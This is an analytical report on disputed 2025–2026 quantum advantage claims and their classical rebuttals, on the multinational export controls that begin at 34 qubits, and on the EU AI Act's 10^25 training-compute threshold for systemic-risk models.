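On 30 July 2026, IBM announced three papers that it said demonstrated quantum advantage. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presented all three as answers to the problem of trusting a result that no classical computer can check. IBM's teams tried to measure the accuracy of the hard computation more directly than earlier teams, which had extrapolated their scores from easier circuits.

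The first paper, from IBM and the University of Chicago, used a mixture of two kinds of gates. Clifford gates can entangle every qubit in a machine, but a classical computer can still follow them efficiently, using a shortcut that works only for those gates. Adding enough T gates makes the shortcut impractical. In the paper's revised version, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, describe an experiment with 64 qubits and 73 layers of two-qubit gates. It works as follows:

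1. The team builds a random Clifford circuit and adds 12 check qubits that detect many of the errors. It discards every run in which a check detects one, which leaves about one run in 2,600.
2. It measures the fidelity of the remaining runs, which is feasible because the circuit contains only Clifford gates. The result was 0.38.
3. It inserts 314 T gates, but only at points where they do not disturb the checks. The checks therefore catch the same errors as before.
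4. It calculates how much fidelity the T gates could cost by making previously harmless errors harmful. The answer was about 0.01. Taking the cautious end of both figures gives a fidelity of at least 0.349, with 95 per cent confidence.

This bound is more than a hundred times Sycamore's fidelity of 0.002, and obtaining it doesn't require simulating the hard circuit. It depends on assumptions about the hardware, including that the T gates add no noise of their own. The team tested the method on versions of the circuit with 5 and 75 T gates, where other ways of estimating the fidelity still work, and the results agreed with the bound. But the method requires trust in whoever operates the machine, so it wouldn't protect a customer renting time on a quantum computer over the internet.

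The circuit IBM announced in July was an earlier one, with 70 qubits in a line and 468 T gates. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, used the linear layout to reduce the memory needed to simulate it. Following the circuit forwards in time would require a table with 2^70 entries. They instead worked from one end of the line to the other, using a table that described the history of the current qubit. Every two layers of gates added one index to this table, so it had only 2^35 entries and fitted on eight GPUs. The number of T gates did not affect the amount of computation required.

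Manabe and colleagues used 256 GPUs to compute, in 37.3 minutes, the exact probabilities of all 2,051 strings that IBM had published. IBM's processor had produced the strings in 16.1 minutes. Generating new strings is a different task, which Manabe and colleagues estimated would take 10.6 minutes at IBM's certified fidelity. They did not run that calculation, so the result is a weak refutation in LaRose's terms. Their probabilities also gave a fidelity estimate of about 0.35, consistent with IBM's lower bound of 0.284 for this circuit. The simulation therefore supported the claim that the processor had performed the task well, even though it undermined the claim that the task was hard.

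IBM's team then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which removed the shortcut. Manabe, Gu and Pan became co-authors of the revised paper. They judged the new 64-qubit circuit impractical to simulate with the exact tensor-network methods they had considered.

Another group reached it by November. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) produced 1,389 strings on eight GPUs in 864 seconds, while IBM's processor took 870 seconds to produce as many. Their program picks the first 44 digits of a string at random, computes the amplitudes of the million or so possible endings, and draws one. Picking the beginning at random introduces a small error because some beginnings are slightly more likely than others. To measure this error, before the run they chose 64 of the strings to audit, which they then recomputed at higher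 precision. The audits gave a lower bound of 0.908 on the fidelity. With only 64 audits, even a perfect sampler could not have got a bound above 0.911.

Qiu and colleagues regard the two running times as equal within the uncertainty, but they could halve theirs by doubling their GPUs. They also beat an older 70-qubit circuit from IBM, which had no T gates but measured its qubits in an unusual way. IBM's team had estimated that a classical computer would need up to 10^25 seconds for it. Because the qubits were so strongly entangled, half of the output digits behaved like fair coin tosses, and the program only had to calculate the other half.

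| IBM circuit | Quantum run | Fidelity | Best classical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates | 1,726 strings in 1,950 seconds | About 0.37 | As many exact samples in 1,265 seconds on 8 GPUs |
| 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates | 2,051 strings in 16.1 minutes | At least 0.284 | Probabilities of all the strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs |
| 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | 1,389 strings in 870 seconds | At least 0.349 | As many strings in 864 seconds on 8 GPUs, with a fidelity of at least 0.908 |
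| 64 qubits, more early T gates | Posted in response to Qiu and colleagues | At least 0.162 | None so far |

According to Qiu and colleagues, the checks made the 64-qubit circuit easier to simulate than it looked. T gates could go only where they would not affect the checks, and good checks leave few such places early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 layers, and 278 were in the last ten. A late T gate can affect few other qubits before the circuit ends, so it makes the circuit only slightly harder to simulate.

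Within a week of the classical submission, IBM's team posted a new version with 35 T gates in the first half of the circuit, which Qiu and colleagues' program can't handle. But the new circuit has seven checks instead of 12, and its certified fidelity is less than half as high. In these two circuits, the harder computation seems to be more difficult to verify. Qiu and colleagues stress that two examples don't establish a rule, and they show that no such rule holds for every circuit, so a future design might be both hard to compute and verifiable.

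The exchange supports Love's advice about separate groups. IBM's team and its first challengers, who were by then working together, had found the ring-shaped circuit intractable with the leading methods they tried. About three months later, outsiders could simulate it by combining known techniques in a new way.

### Measurements with no classical answer to compare

The other two IBM papers report average values instead of strings. Qedma, an Israeli company that makes error-reduction software, worked with BlueQubit and the Japanese research institute RIKEN on a quantum system that receives repeated pulses of energy. They tracked its magnetisation on up to 74 qubits and saw long-lived oscillations. IBM says that two leading classical methods, run on one of the world's largest supercomputers, failed to reproduce the oscillations and gave conflicting results in the hardest cases.

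The team corrected for noise in two ways. According to *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026), the more rigorous correction agreed with reliable classical results for about 11 pulse cycles on 51 qubits. After cycle 16, it needed too many measurements to be practical, so the results for the late oscillations depend on the second correction, which extrapolates and lacks the first method's guarantee. The team repeated some of the measurements on a Quantinuum machine, whose errors have different causes, and the results matched within the statistical uncertainty.

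Algorithmiq's team measured an operator Loschmidt echo on 56 qubits. The computer runs a system forwards in time, then backwards with a slight change, and the echo measures how closely a chosen quantity returns to its original form. A value of 1 means a perfect return. The tracker already listed other experiments of this kind, on 49 and 70 qubits, and the results show how the methods drifted apart as the circuits grew:

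| Circuit | IBM processors | Monte Carlo program | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 qubits, 648 gates | 0.824 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 0.649 to 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.882 |
| 70 qubits, 1,872 gates | 0.673 | 0.614 | 0.874 |

All three approaches give similar values for the smallest circuit. For the larger ones, belief propagation gives a much higher value than the other two, and without error bars the table can't show which answer is right. When a quantum computer's result differs from that of every classical program, the quantum result could be either more accurate or wrong.

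To address this, Algorithmiq's team repeated its measurement on what IBM describes as effectively five quantum computers with different noise, and got consistent results. The team also showed that a good model of a machine's noise can produce an answer with proper error bars. The user then has to validate the noise model instead of the answer, which should be easier. However, agreement between the five machines is weaker evidence if they share a source of error that the model leaves out.

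Neither paper appears to have received a published classical reply by early December 2026. Four months is a short time, though, and a similar result from another project did not last. In that experiment, an IBM processor simulated the Fermi–Hubbard model, a standard description of electrons in a solid, in 166 seconds, 36 times faster than the classical simulation it was first compared with. In August, *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (2026) described a classical simulation that was faster than the quantum processor.

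### Google's Quantum Echoes

The advantage claim from Google's 2025 Quantum Echoes experiment has lasted longer. The experiment measured out-of-time-order correlators, which track how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The processor runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, and runs the circuit in reverse. The team watches another qubit, which returns to its starting state if the disturbance hasn't reached it and may not if it has. Versions of the measurement that repeat this loop seem to be much harder to simulate.

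Google's team used 65 qubits of its Willow processor for the largest circuits. *Quantum Advantage* gives the quantum time as 2.1 hours per circuit and Google's estimate for the Frontier supercomputer as 3.2 years, a ratio of about 13,000. Google and BlueQubit had previously claimed much larger gaps, and a classical improvement of the size that overturned those claims would easily close this one. However, the result is a number rather than a collection of random strings, so a second quantum computer could repeat the measurement and compare.

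Google's team had tested several classical methods, but not the tensor networks with belief propagation that had done well against IBM and D-Wave. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) evaluated that method in April. The method is infeasible because Google's circuits create too much entanglement to compress, and because the chip's dense grid of links contains short loops that make belief propagation inaccurate.

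In November, *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) presented an efficient method for simulating the simplest of these correlators on a line of qubits. Two of its authors had been student researchers at Google. The method doesn't overturn Google's claim, which concerns more complicated correlators on a two-dimensional chip. No published simulation seems to have reproduced the full experiment.

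### Whether anyone has achieved quantum advantage

Hangleiter had expected an overwhelming majority of colleagues to answer yes to this question, and was surprised when fewer than half did. An informal poll is a poor measure of the exact level of support, but there was clearly no consensus. Hangleiter's own answer is yes, based on the random-circuit experiments that followed Sycamore.

Hangleiter takes most seriously the objection that the best theoretical evidence of hardness applies to nearly perfect machines, while most of the experiments had fidelities around 0.1 per cent. Hangleiter replies that nobody has found an efficient way to exploit this low fidelity, despite years of trying, and that belief in the hardness of any computing problem ultimately rests on similar evidence. Hangleiter also rejects the opposite view, that Sycamore settled the matter because its task takes a classical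 computer exponential time, since even a five-qubit experiment would show an advantage by that standard.

The philosopher Amit Hagar is much more sceptical. *The NISQ Trap* (Hagar, 2026) examines machines without full error correction, known as noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) devices. Hagar argues that, with one exception, every leading claim of advantage on such a device has within 18 months been reproduced classically, been shown to have an easily simulated structure, or been undercut by a theorem ruling out a lasting advantage. Hagar's explanation is that noisy machines can run only circuits that are fairly shallow, local or highly structured, and classical programs exploit the same features. After more than thirty announcements, Hagar says, the burden of proof lies with those who defend the claims. The exception is Quantum Echoes, which Hagar also doubts because the team had to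 scale up its measured signal about twentyfold and could validate this correction only on smaller systems.

In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, posted in July 2026 shortly before IBM's announcement, Aaronson replied that random-circuit experiments had clearly passed the reach of existing classical computers about two years earlier, barring a breakthrough in algorithms. He gave particular weight to Quantinuum's experiments, which had so few gate errors that he no longer considers them very noisy. The post also names Quantum Echoes and simulations of the two-dimensional Fermi–Hubbard model as strong candidates for a verifiable advantage. *QSim-Arena* (2026), which calls quantum advantage a comparison between "two moving targets", lists such simulations on 56 trapped-ion and 72 superconducting qubits as beyond exact classical methods.

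Much of their argument is about an October 2025 theorem on noisy random circuits. Aaronson objected that the theorem's algorithm takes time exponential in the circuit's depth. Hagar answered, in the comments on Aaronson's post, that the paper's main result removes this dependence, because noise makes a deep circuit behave like a shallow one. Aaronson replied that this happens only once noise has destroyed nearly all the information, and that current machines still produce a measurable signal. Hagar disputed that description of the theorem and pointed out that the teams had estimated this signal by extrapolation.

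Hagar concedes that the theorem depends on an assumption about noise, that it describes what happens as circuits grow, and that nobody has reproduced the samples from Google's Willow chip. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to count an existing experiment as defeated. It may show that the advantage can't grow forever without error correction, which Aaronson accepts, but it doesn't reproduce the samples. If defeats based only on such theorems are excluded, Hagar's pattern fits the structured experiments much better than the large random-circuit ones. It closely fits IBM's first sampling circuits, which came after the exchange.

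The random-circuit experiments have survived partly because they have so little structure, which also makes them hard to check. Aaronson and Hagar both regard this difficulty as their main drawback. Lanes and colleagues require validation, so these experiments do not qualify under their framework, while Hangleiter accepts the indirect evidence for them as normal experimental physics. People can therefore agree on which circuits have been simulated and still disagree on whether quantum advantage exists.

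Hangleiter wants the next experiments to use about 100 error-corrected qubits, which would require 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits. The first goal would be an advantage that survives as machines grow. The second would be to run circuits with built-in symmetries that make the output easier to verify, and Hangleiter says the first large experiments of this kind have already taken place. The last would be a test that a customer could run using only the output, without trusting the machine's owner.

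## Export controls that begin at 34 qubits

Between May 2023 and October 2024, while physicists still disagreed about whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, eleven countries began to require a licence for exporting a quantum computer with at least 34 qubits and a low enough error rate. The countries set nearly identical limits, and most gave no reason for the numbers. At least two of the machines behind the best-known advantage claims would not need a licence under these rules.

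### The table of limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 6 September 2024, classifies a quantum computer by its number of physical qubits and its C-NOT error. Physical qubits are hardware qubits before any error correction, and the C-NOT error is the average error rate of controlled-NOT gates between neighbouring qubits. An exporter needs a licence if the machine's error rate is at or below the limit for its number of qubits.

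| Physical qubits | Licence needed if C-NOT error is at most | Errors expected in one full layer |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate | No limit |

The last column gives the expected number of errors if every qubit takes part in one two-qubit gate, which is half the number of qubits times the error rate. This calculation is not part of the rule. It uses the smallest machine in each band and the highest error rate that still requires a licence.

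The rule counts qubits only if they work, the operator can set, change and read them, and the machine can perform a two-qubit gate between any pair, directly or indirectly. The rule does not specify how to measure the C-NOT gate's error. Gates can perform worse when neighbouring gates run at the same time, so the result may depend on which test the exporter chooses.

The licence requirement covers every destination, but the chance of approval varies. Officials presume approval for a list of partner countries and refusal for two lists of countries of concern, both of which include China. They decide other cases individually. Exporters do not need a licence when shipping to a country that has adopted equivalent controls. The rule also covers qubit chips, control electronics, powerful low-temperature refrigerators, purified silicon and germanium, and the technical knowledge needed to develop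 these items.

### Why the limit loosens with size

The rule treats a machine's qubit count and error rate as signs of progress towards a very large quantum computer. A high qubit count shows that engineers can build and connect the parts, and a low error rate shows that the qubits are good. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that the two together are a better measure of progress than either alone, because a small machine with excellent gates may be easier to scale up than a bigger one with poor gates.

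Bigger machines can tolerate more errors because they have qubits to spare for error correction. According to Nguyen (2025), in *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?*, each error-corrected, or "logical", qubit currently takes between 30 and 10,000 physical qubits. Even at 30 to one, 34 physical qubits make only one logical qubit, while 2,000 make 66. A 34-qubit machine therefore has to rely almost entirely on the accuracy of its gates.

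The table makes sense only as a way of catching progress towards error-corrected machines, because it does not rank machines by what they can compute today. A 1,100-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.6 per cent needs a licence, while a 56-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.15 per cent does not, although the second is far better at running a circuit without error correction. If each machine uses all its qubits, two-qubit errors alone reduce the first machine's fidelity to less than 4 per cent after a single layer, while the second machine's fidelity is still about 43 per cent after 20 layers.

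Even then, the published reasoning doesn't fully account for the table. The bureau says the error rate a machine can tolerate levels off at about 1 per cent around 2,000 qubits. That would suggest a 1 per cent limit for the top band, but that band has no limit. The rule also doesn't explain why the limit jumps tenfold at 100 qubits and then rises in even steps. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a machine with 100 qubits needs a licence and one with 99 doesn't, so a manufacturer could avoid the control by leaving out one qubit.

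An AI rule that uses only training compute is like a qubit count without an error rate, because it measures the size of the effort but not the quality of the result. The quantum table shows that a second measurement can help, but someone then has to decide how much quality makes up for a smaller size.

### Real machines against the table

For a machine the size of Google's Sycamore, the limit on the controlled-NOT error rate is 0.01 per cent. Sycamore's two-qubit error rate was 0.62 per cent, which is 62 times the limit and too high for the machine to need a licence under this entry. The comparison is inexact because Sycamore's built-in two-qubit gate was not a controlled-NOT, but building a controlled-NOT out of several imperfect gates would be unlikely to reduce the error.

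The trapped-ion company Quantinuum described its H2-1 processor, when it reached 56 qubits, as "impossible to classically simulate". In experiments, the processor had a two-qubit error rate of about 0.15 per cent, which is 15 times the limit for a machine of that size, so it would not need a licence. A 98-qubit machine with the same error rate would not need one either. At 200 qubits the limit rises to 0.2 per cent, and a machine with the same gates would need a licence.

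The controls depend on error rates as well as qubit counts, so the practical threshold is higher than the 34 qubits reported in the press. At one error in a thousand gates, about the best that current hardware achieves, the controls begin at 100 qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is controlled only if it makes no more than one error in ten thousand gates.

The error rate can still determine whether a larger machine needs a licence. IBM's Condor processor, announced in December 2023, has 1,121 qubits, which Nguyen gives as the highest number achieved. It would need a licence if its C-NOT error were 0.6 per cent or less. D-Wave's larger annealer has 5,627 qubits, far more than the top band requires, but the rule excludes annealers. D-Wave can therefore export them without regard to this table, whether or not its advantage claim, one of the most disputed, is true.

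### Identical numbers and few reasons

Nguyen lists the countries that adopted the limits: Spain, France, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Canada, Germany, Italy, Finland, Norway, the United States and the Netherlands. South Korea had introduced similar restrictions. Most of these governments published the table before the US rule appeared, without explaining the numbers.

*New Scientist* asked governments where the matching wording had come from. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* reports that the UK government refused to explain, citing security. A spokesperson for the French embassy said the controls came from "multilateral negotiations conducted over several years" under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. Those negotiations explain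 why the numbers are identical, but not what 34 qubits is supposed to represent.

Christopher Monroe of IonQ, which builds quantum computers, said of the limits, "I have no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*. In *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers*, Germany's research network, DFN, found no valid official justification for the limits, which it said also covered systems too weak for practical use.

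The Bureau of Industry and Security has since given part of the missing explanation in the US rule. It says that a "near-term generation" of machines will have 34 or more qubits at the specified error rates, and that this level of sophistication justifies controls. But Nguyen points out that the rule cites no scientific studies and names no expert body that officials consulted. The rule also doesn't explain why machines become sophisticated enough to control at 34 qubits rather than 30.

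Governments may have good reasons for keeping some of this secret. If the 34-qubit figure came from intelligence about a particular foreign programme, publishing the reason could reveal what they know. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling when the reason no longer applies. An AI threshold with a secret basis would probably have the same problem. Developers could comply with it, but independent researchers could not tell whether new evidence justified raising or lowering it.

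### Does 34 mark the edge of ordinary simulation?

A threshold of 34 qubits is far too low to mark the limit of what the best supercomputers can simulate, since the record for simulations that store a full list of amplitudes is 50 qubits. The number may have been chosen because it is roughly where ordinary computers can no longer simulate a quantum computer. The full list for 34 qubits takes about 275 gigabytes, which is more than a typical personal computer can hold, though a large server can hold it.

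The error limits fit the simulation guess even less well. Quantinuum's 56-qubit machine falls outside the table, although nobody has simulated its random-circuit experiments. The US explanation covers scaling and error correction but not simulation. The officials who first proposed 34 qubits may still have had simulation in mind, but the published rule does not confirm it.

Even if the guess were right, being hard to simulate would not make a machine dangerous. Random circuit sampling is hard to simulate, but almost nobody needs its output. Nguyen quotes an estimate that breaking strong encryption in eight hours would take 20 million qubits, which is 10,000 times the start of the top band. Better algorithms and hardware could lower that estimate, but 34 qubits is still far below what a known threat would require.

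A faster classical program can't overturn the rule as it can an advantage claim, because a machine's position in the table depends only on its own hardware. An exporter can work out whether it needs a licence without knowing the latest simulation results. The drawback is that after a breakthrough in simulation, or in the algorithms that make quantum computers dangerous, the limits stay the same until officials change them.

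### The case for acting early

Governments justify the controls by what a 34-qubit machine could lead to, and do not claim that it can break encryption. The Dutch trade minister, in a statement quoted by Nguyen, said quantum computers make "a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications". If officials waited until a machine was dangerous, the parts, designs and skilled people needed to build it might already have spread, and a licence can only stop future shipments.

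This weakens Nguyen's criticism that the limits describe machines with 2,000 qubits, which nobody can yet build. The controls begin at 34 qubits, and the rule is deliberately written to cover future machines. Nguyen offers a similar explanation, that the real target is the network of laboratories, equipment and researchers working towards large machines. But on this account, governments are responding to a shared vision of what quantum computers might do, which can go well beyond what engineers are able to build.

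It also matters that countries adopt matching rules, because an exporter refused a licence in one country then can't simply lose the sale to a rival in another. The United States proposed an entry for quantum computers in 2021, but Lawfare reported that it stalled, partly over fears that restrictions by one country would slow progress and hurt competitiveness. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a security reason for acting together. In a statement quoted in *The U.S. will impose new export controls on quantum computing* (Hawkins, 2024), he said that aligned controls make it much harder for adversaries to develop and use the technology.

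Countries could not formalize this alignment through the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the shared list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Countries that agreed on the quantum limits therefore put them into national law one by one.

Early controls have drawbacks even if the threat is real. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that more than half of US degrees in quantum-related fields go to temporary residents. Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. The bureau judged that requiring individual licences for staff from countries of concern would be "devastating" to the field, so it instead gave general permission and required employers to file annual reports.

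Controls also can't stop other countries from building their own machines, as USTC has done in China. Nobody can observe how fast such work would have gone without the rules, so it is hard to measure how much they slow it.

The UK government said in the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) that no other policy would achieve the same result as the controls. It held no formal consultation and prepared no full impact assessment, though it expected a higher impact on a small number of quantum companies. The United States also brought its rule into force without consulting first, but invited comments for the following 60 days.

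### Changes since 2024

In France, the Ministère de l'Économie's *Arrêté du 27 mars 2025 modifiant l'arrêté du 2 février 2024* (2025) replaced the whole list of controlled goods. It kept all eight quantum bands, every error limit and the exclusion for annealers.

The European Union then added quantum computers to its common list as entry 4A506, effective 15 November 2025. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the update included risks that EU member states wanted to address but on which the multilateral groups could not agree unanimously. Rules that had begun as separate national measures thus became EU law without Wassenaar's approval.

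The UK followed a month later, when the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) announced that the UK's quantum entry would move to the same number, 4A506, on 16 December 2025. The notice describes this as a transfer of the existing control to a different list, to match the EU's numbering and simplify compliance. The Department for Business and Trade had decided in 2024 that the original regulations needed no statutory review clause, so they set no date by which the government must reconsider the 34-qubit threshold.

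## The EU's 10^25 training-compute threshold

Under the quantum export rules, a machine's place in a table determines whether it needs a licence. The EU's AI Act applies its threshold more flexibly. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable, but the company that made it can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category, and it can change the threshold. Governments and researchers have been urging it to do so since at least 2025, but the threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026.

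### What the law presumes

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two ways for such a model to enter the systemic-risk category:

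- The model has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

The first route uses the 10^25 threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that the Commission expects this level of capability to change as models improve. The compute threshold, however, like the quantum export limits, stays the same until officials amend it.

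By law, a model below 10^25 that matches the most advanced ones already belongs in the category, and its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, already has the extra duties. But a provider only has to notify the Commission when its model meets a stated requirement. Until the Commission adopts further criteria, the only such requirements are the compute threshold and a related one for modified models. Because the definition moves while the threshold stays fixed, the provider of a very efficient model could have the extra duties without having to notify the Commission.

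### Duties and penalties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material, and most must keep technical documentation. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. Open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork unless they are in the systemic-risk category.

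These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

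On 24 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties, so the classification already affects which questions companies have to answer.

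### Contesting the classification

Article 52 and the Commission's guidelines set out the procedure:

1. Before the main training run begins, the provider estimates how much compute the model will take in total.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider keeps track of the total for as long as the model is in use.
3. The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It should support them with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet.
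4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. Before a rejection, the provider sees a draft and can respond.

The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The further a model's compute exceeds 10^25, the more weight the Commission gives to that number. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the arguments, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

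Much of this evidence comes from the developer, and low benchmark scores would help its case, so the Commission would have good reason to check how hard the developer tried to get high scores.

### Designating a model below the line

The second route lets the Commission designate a model whatever its training compute, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of compute. The annex also covers benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities, and how many businesses and people use it, so the Commission can weigh evidence that a compute threshold leaves out.

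In this case the extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least six more months to ask again.

Designation could cover a capable model trained with little compute, but someone at the Commission or on the scientific panel has to notice the model first, usually after training ends.

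### Which operations count

The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. The guidelines interpret this as all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions:

| Computation | Counted? | Reason in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes | It changes the model's parameters directly |
| Generating training data that stays private | Yes | It contributes to the model's capabilities |
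| Generating training data that is public | No | Others may be unable to tell it from ordinary public data |
| Training an existing model whose parameters go into the new one | Yes | The new model is built from those parameters |
| Training a larger "parent" model that the new one learns from | No | None stated |
| Training helper models, such as those that grade answers | No | None stated |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | They don't improve the model |
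| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No | The benefit reaches the model only through people |

Generating private training data can add a lot to the compute total, because discarded material counts too. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it has to include the computation for all 100. Low-precision operations count the same as any others, even though chips can do them faster.

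These details can decide whether a model is above or below the threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10^24 operations for the main stage of training, would pass 10^25 if fine-tuning and private data added a little over 3 per cent. If only the main stage counted, as Heim and Koessler prefer, the model would stay below the threshold however much compute was used afterwards. One of their reasons is that companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, often without the original developer, and would have to recalculate the total each time.

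The Commission also uses a much lower compute figure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Its guidelines suggest that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But they make exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 operations to train, because it can do just one kind of task. The Commission can let what a model does override the compute figure here because it is easy to see that a transcription program is narrow, whereas it is harder to judge whether a general-purpose model is among the world's most advanced.

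### Models that another company modifies

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the additional training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new data takes more computation on a larger model.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The limit for modifications is a third of that, or about 1.3 × 10^25. Training on each additional token takes about six operations per parameter, or 2.4 × 10^12 in total, so a company modifying the model would reach the limit after roughly 5.2 trillion more tokens. The company would then have the duties of a systemic-risk provider, because the law presumes that a modified version of such a model also has high-impact capabilities.

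If the second company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the limit for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For Llama, that would lower the limit from 5.2 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently come near the one-third limit and calls the rule primarily forward-looking. It expects modifications of this size to change a model significantly. Smaller modifications can too, so the rule may miss some of those that add the most risk.

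### How many models are above the line

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. It lists another 22 that probably took fewer, though it can't rule them out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher.

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten of them speculative. Many developers don't publish enough for Epoch to calculate training compute directly, so it estimates the compute of some language models from their benchmark scores, based on how scores relate to compute in models where both are known. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, wrongly putting it above the threshold,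 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high.

The method is also circular for a regulator. The threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, but outsiders who can't see the compute estimate it from capability tests.

The 33 models differ from those the Act covers. The list includes one model that was still in training and three video generators, which may not count as general-purpose, and some of the developers may not offer their models in the EU. The list also counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one model.

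*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. This is a median estimate, with a 90 per cent probability that the number will be between 103 and 306. The forecast uses an estimate that the world's total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year. It assumes that 40 per cent of this compute will go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training share among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

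In this forecast, each year adds more models than the one before. Kumar and Manning point out that their data cover only notable models and ignore modified versions, which could make the forecast too low. But the forecast also includes models that no one will offer in the EU, and it would be too high if developers improved their models through more efficient training instead of more compute.

### The argument that 10^25 is out of date

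The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the law "initially" set the threshold at 10^25 to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls the figure an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" and leaves the Commission to decide when that is. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it drafts itself.

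Many companies can now obtain the computing power required. About 2,300 Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10^25 operations in 100 days, assuming they ran at half the peak speed given in the guidelines.

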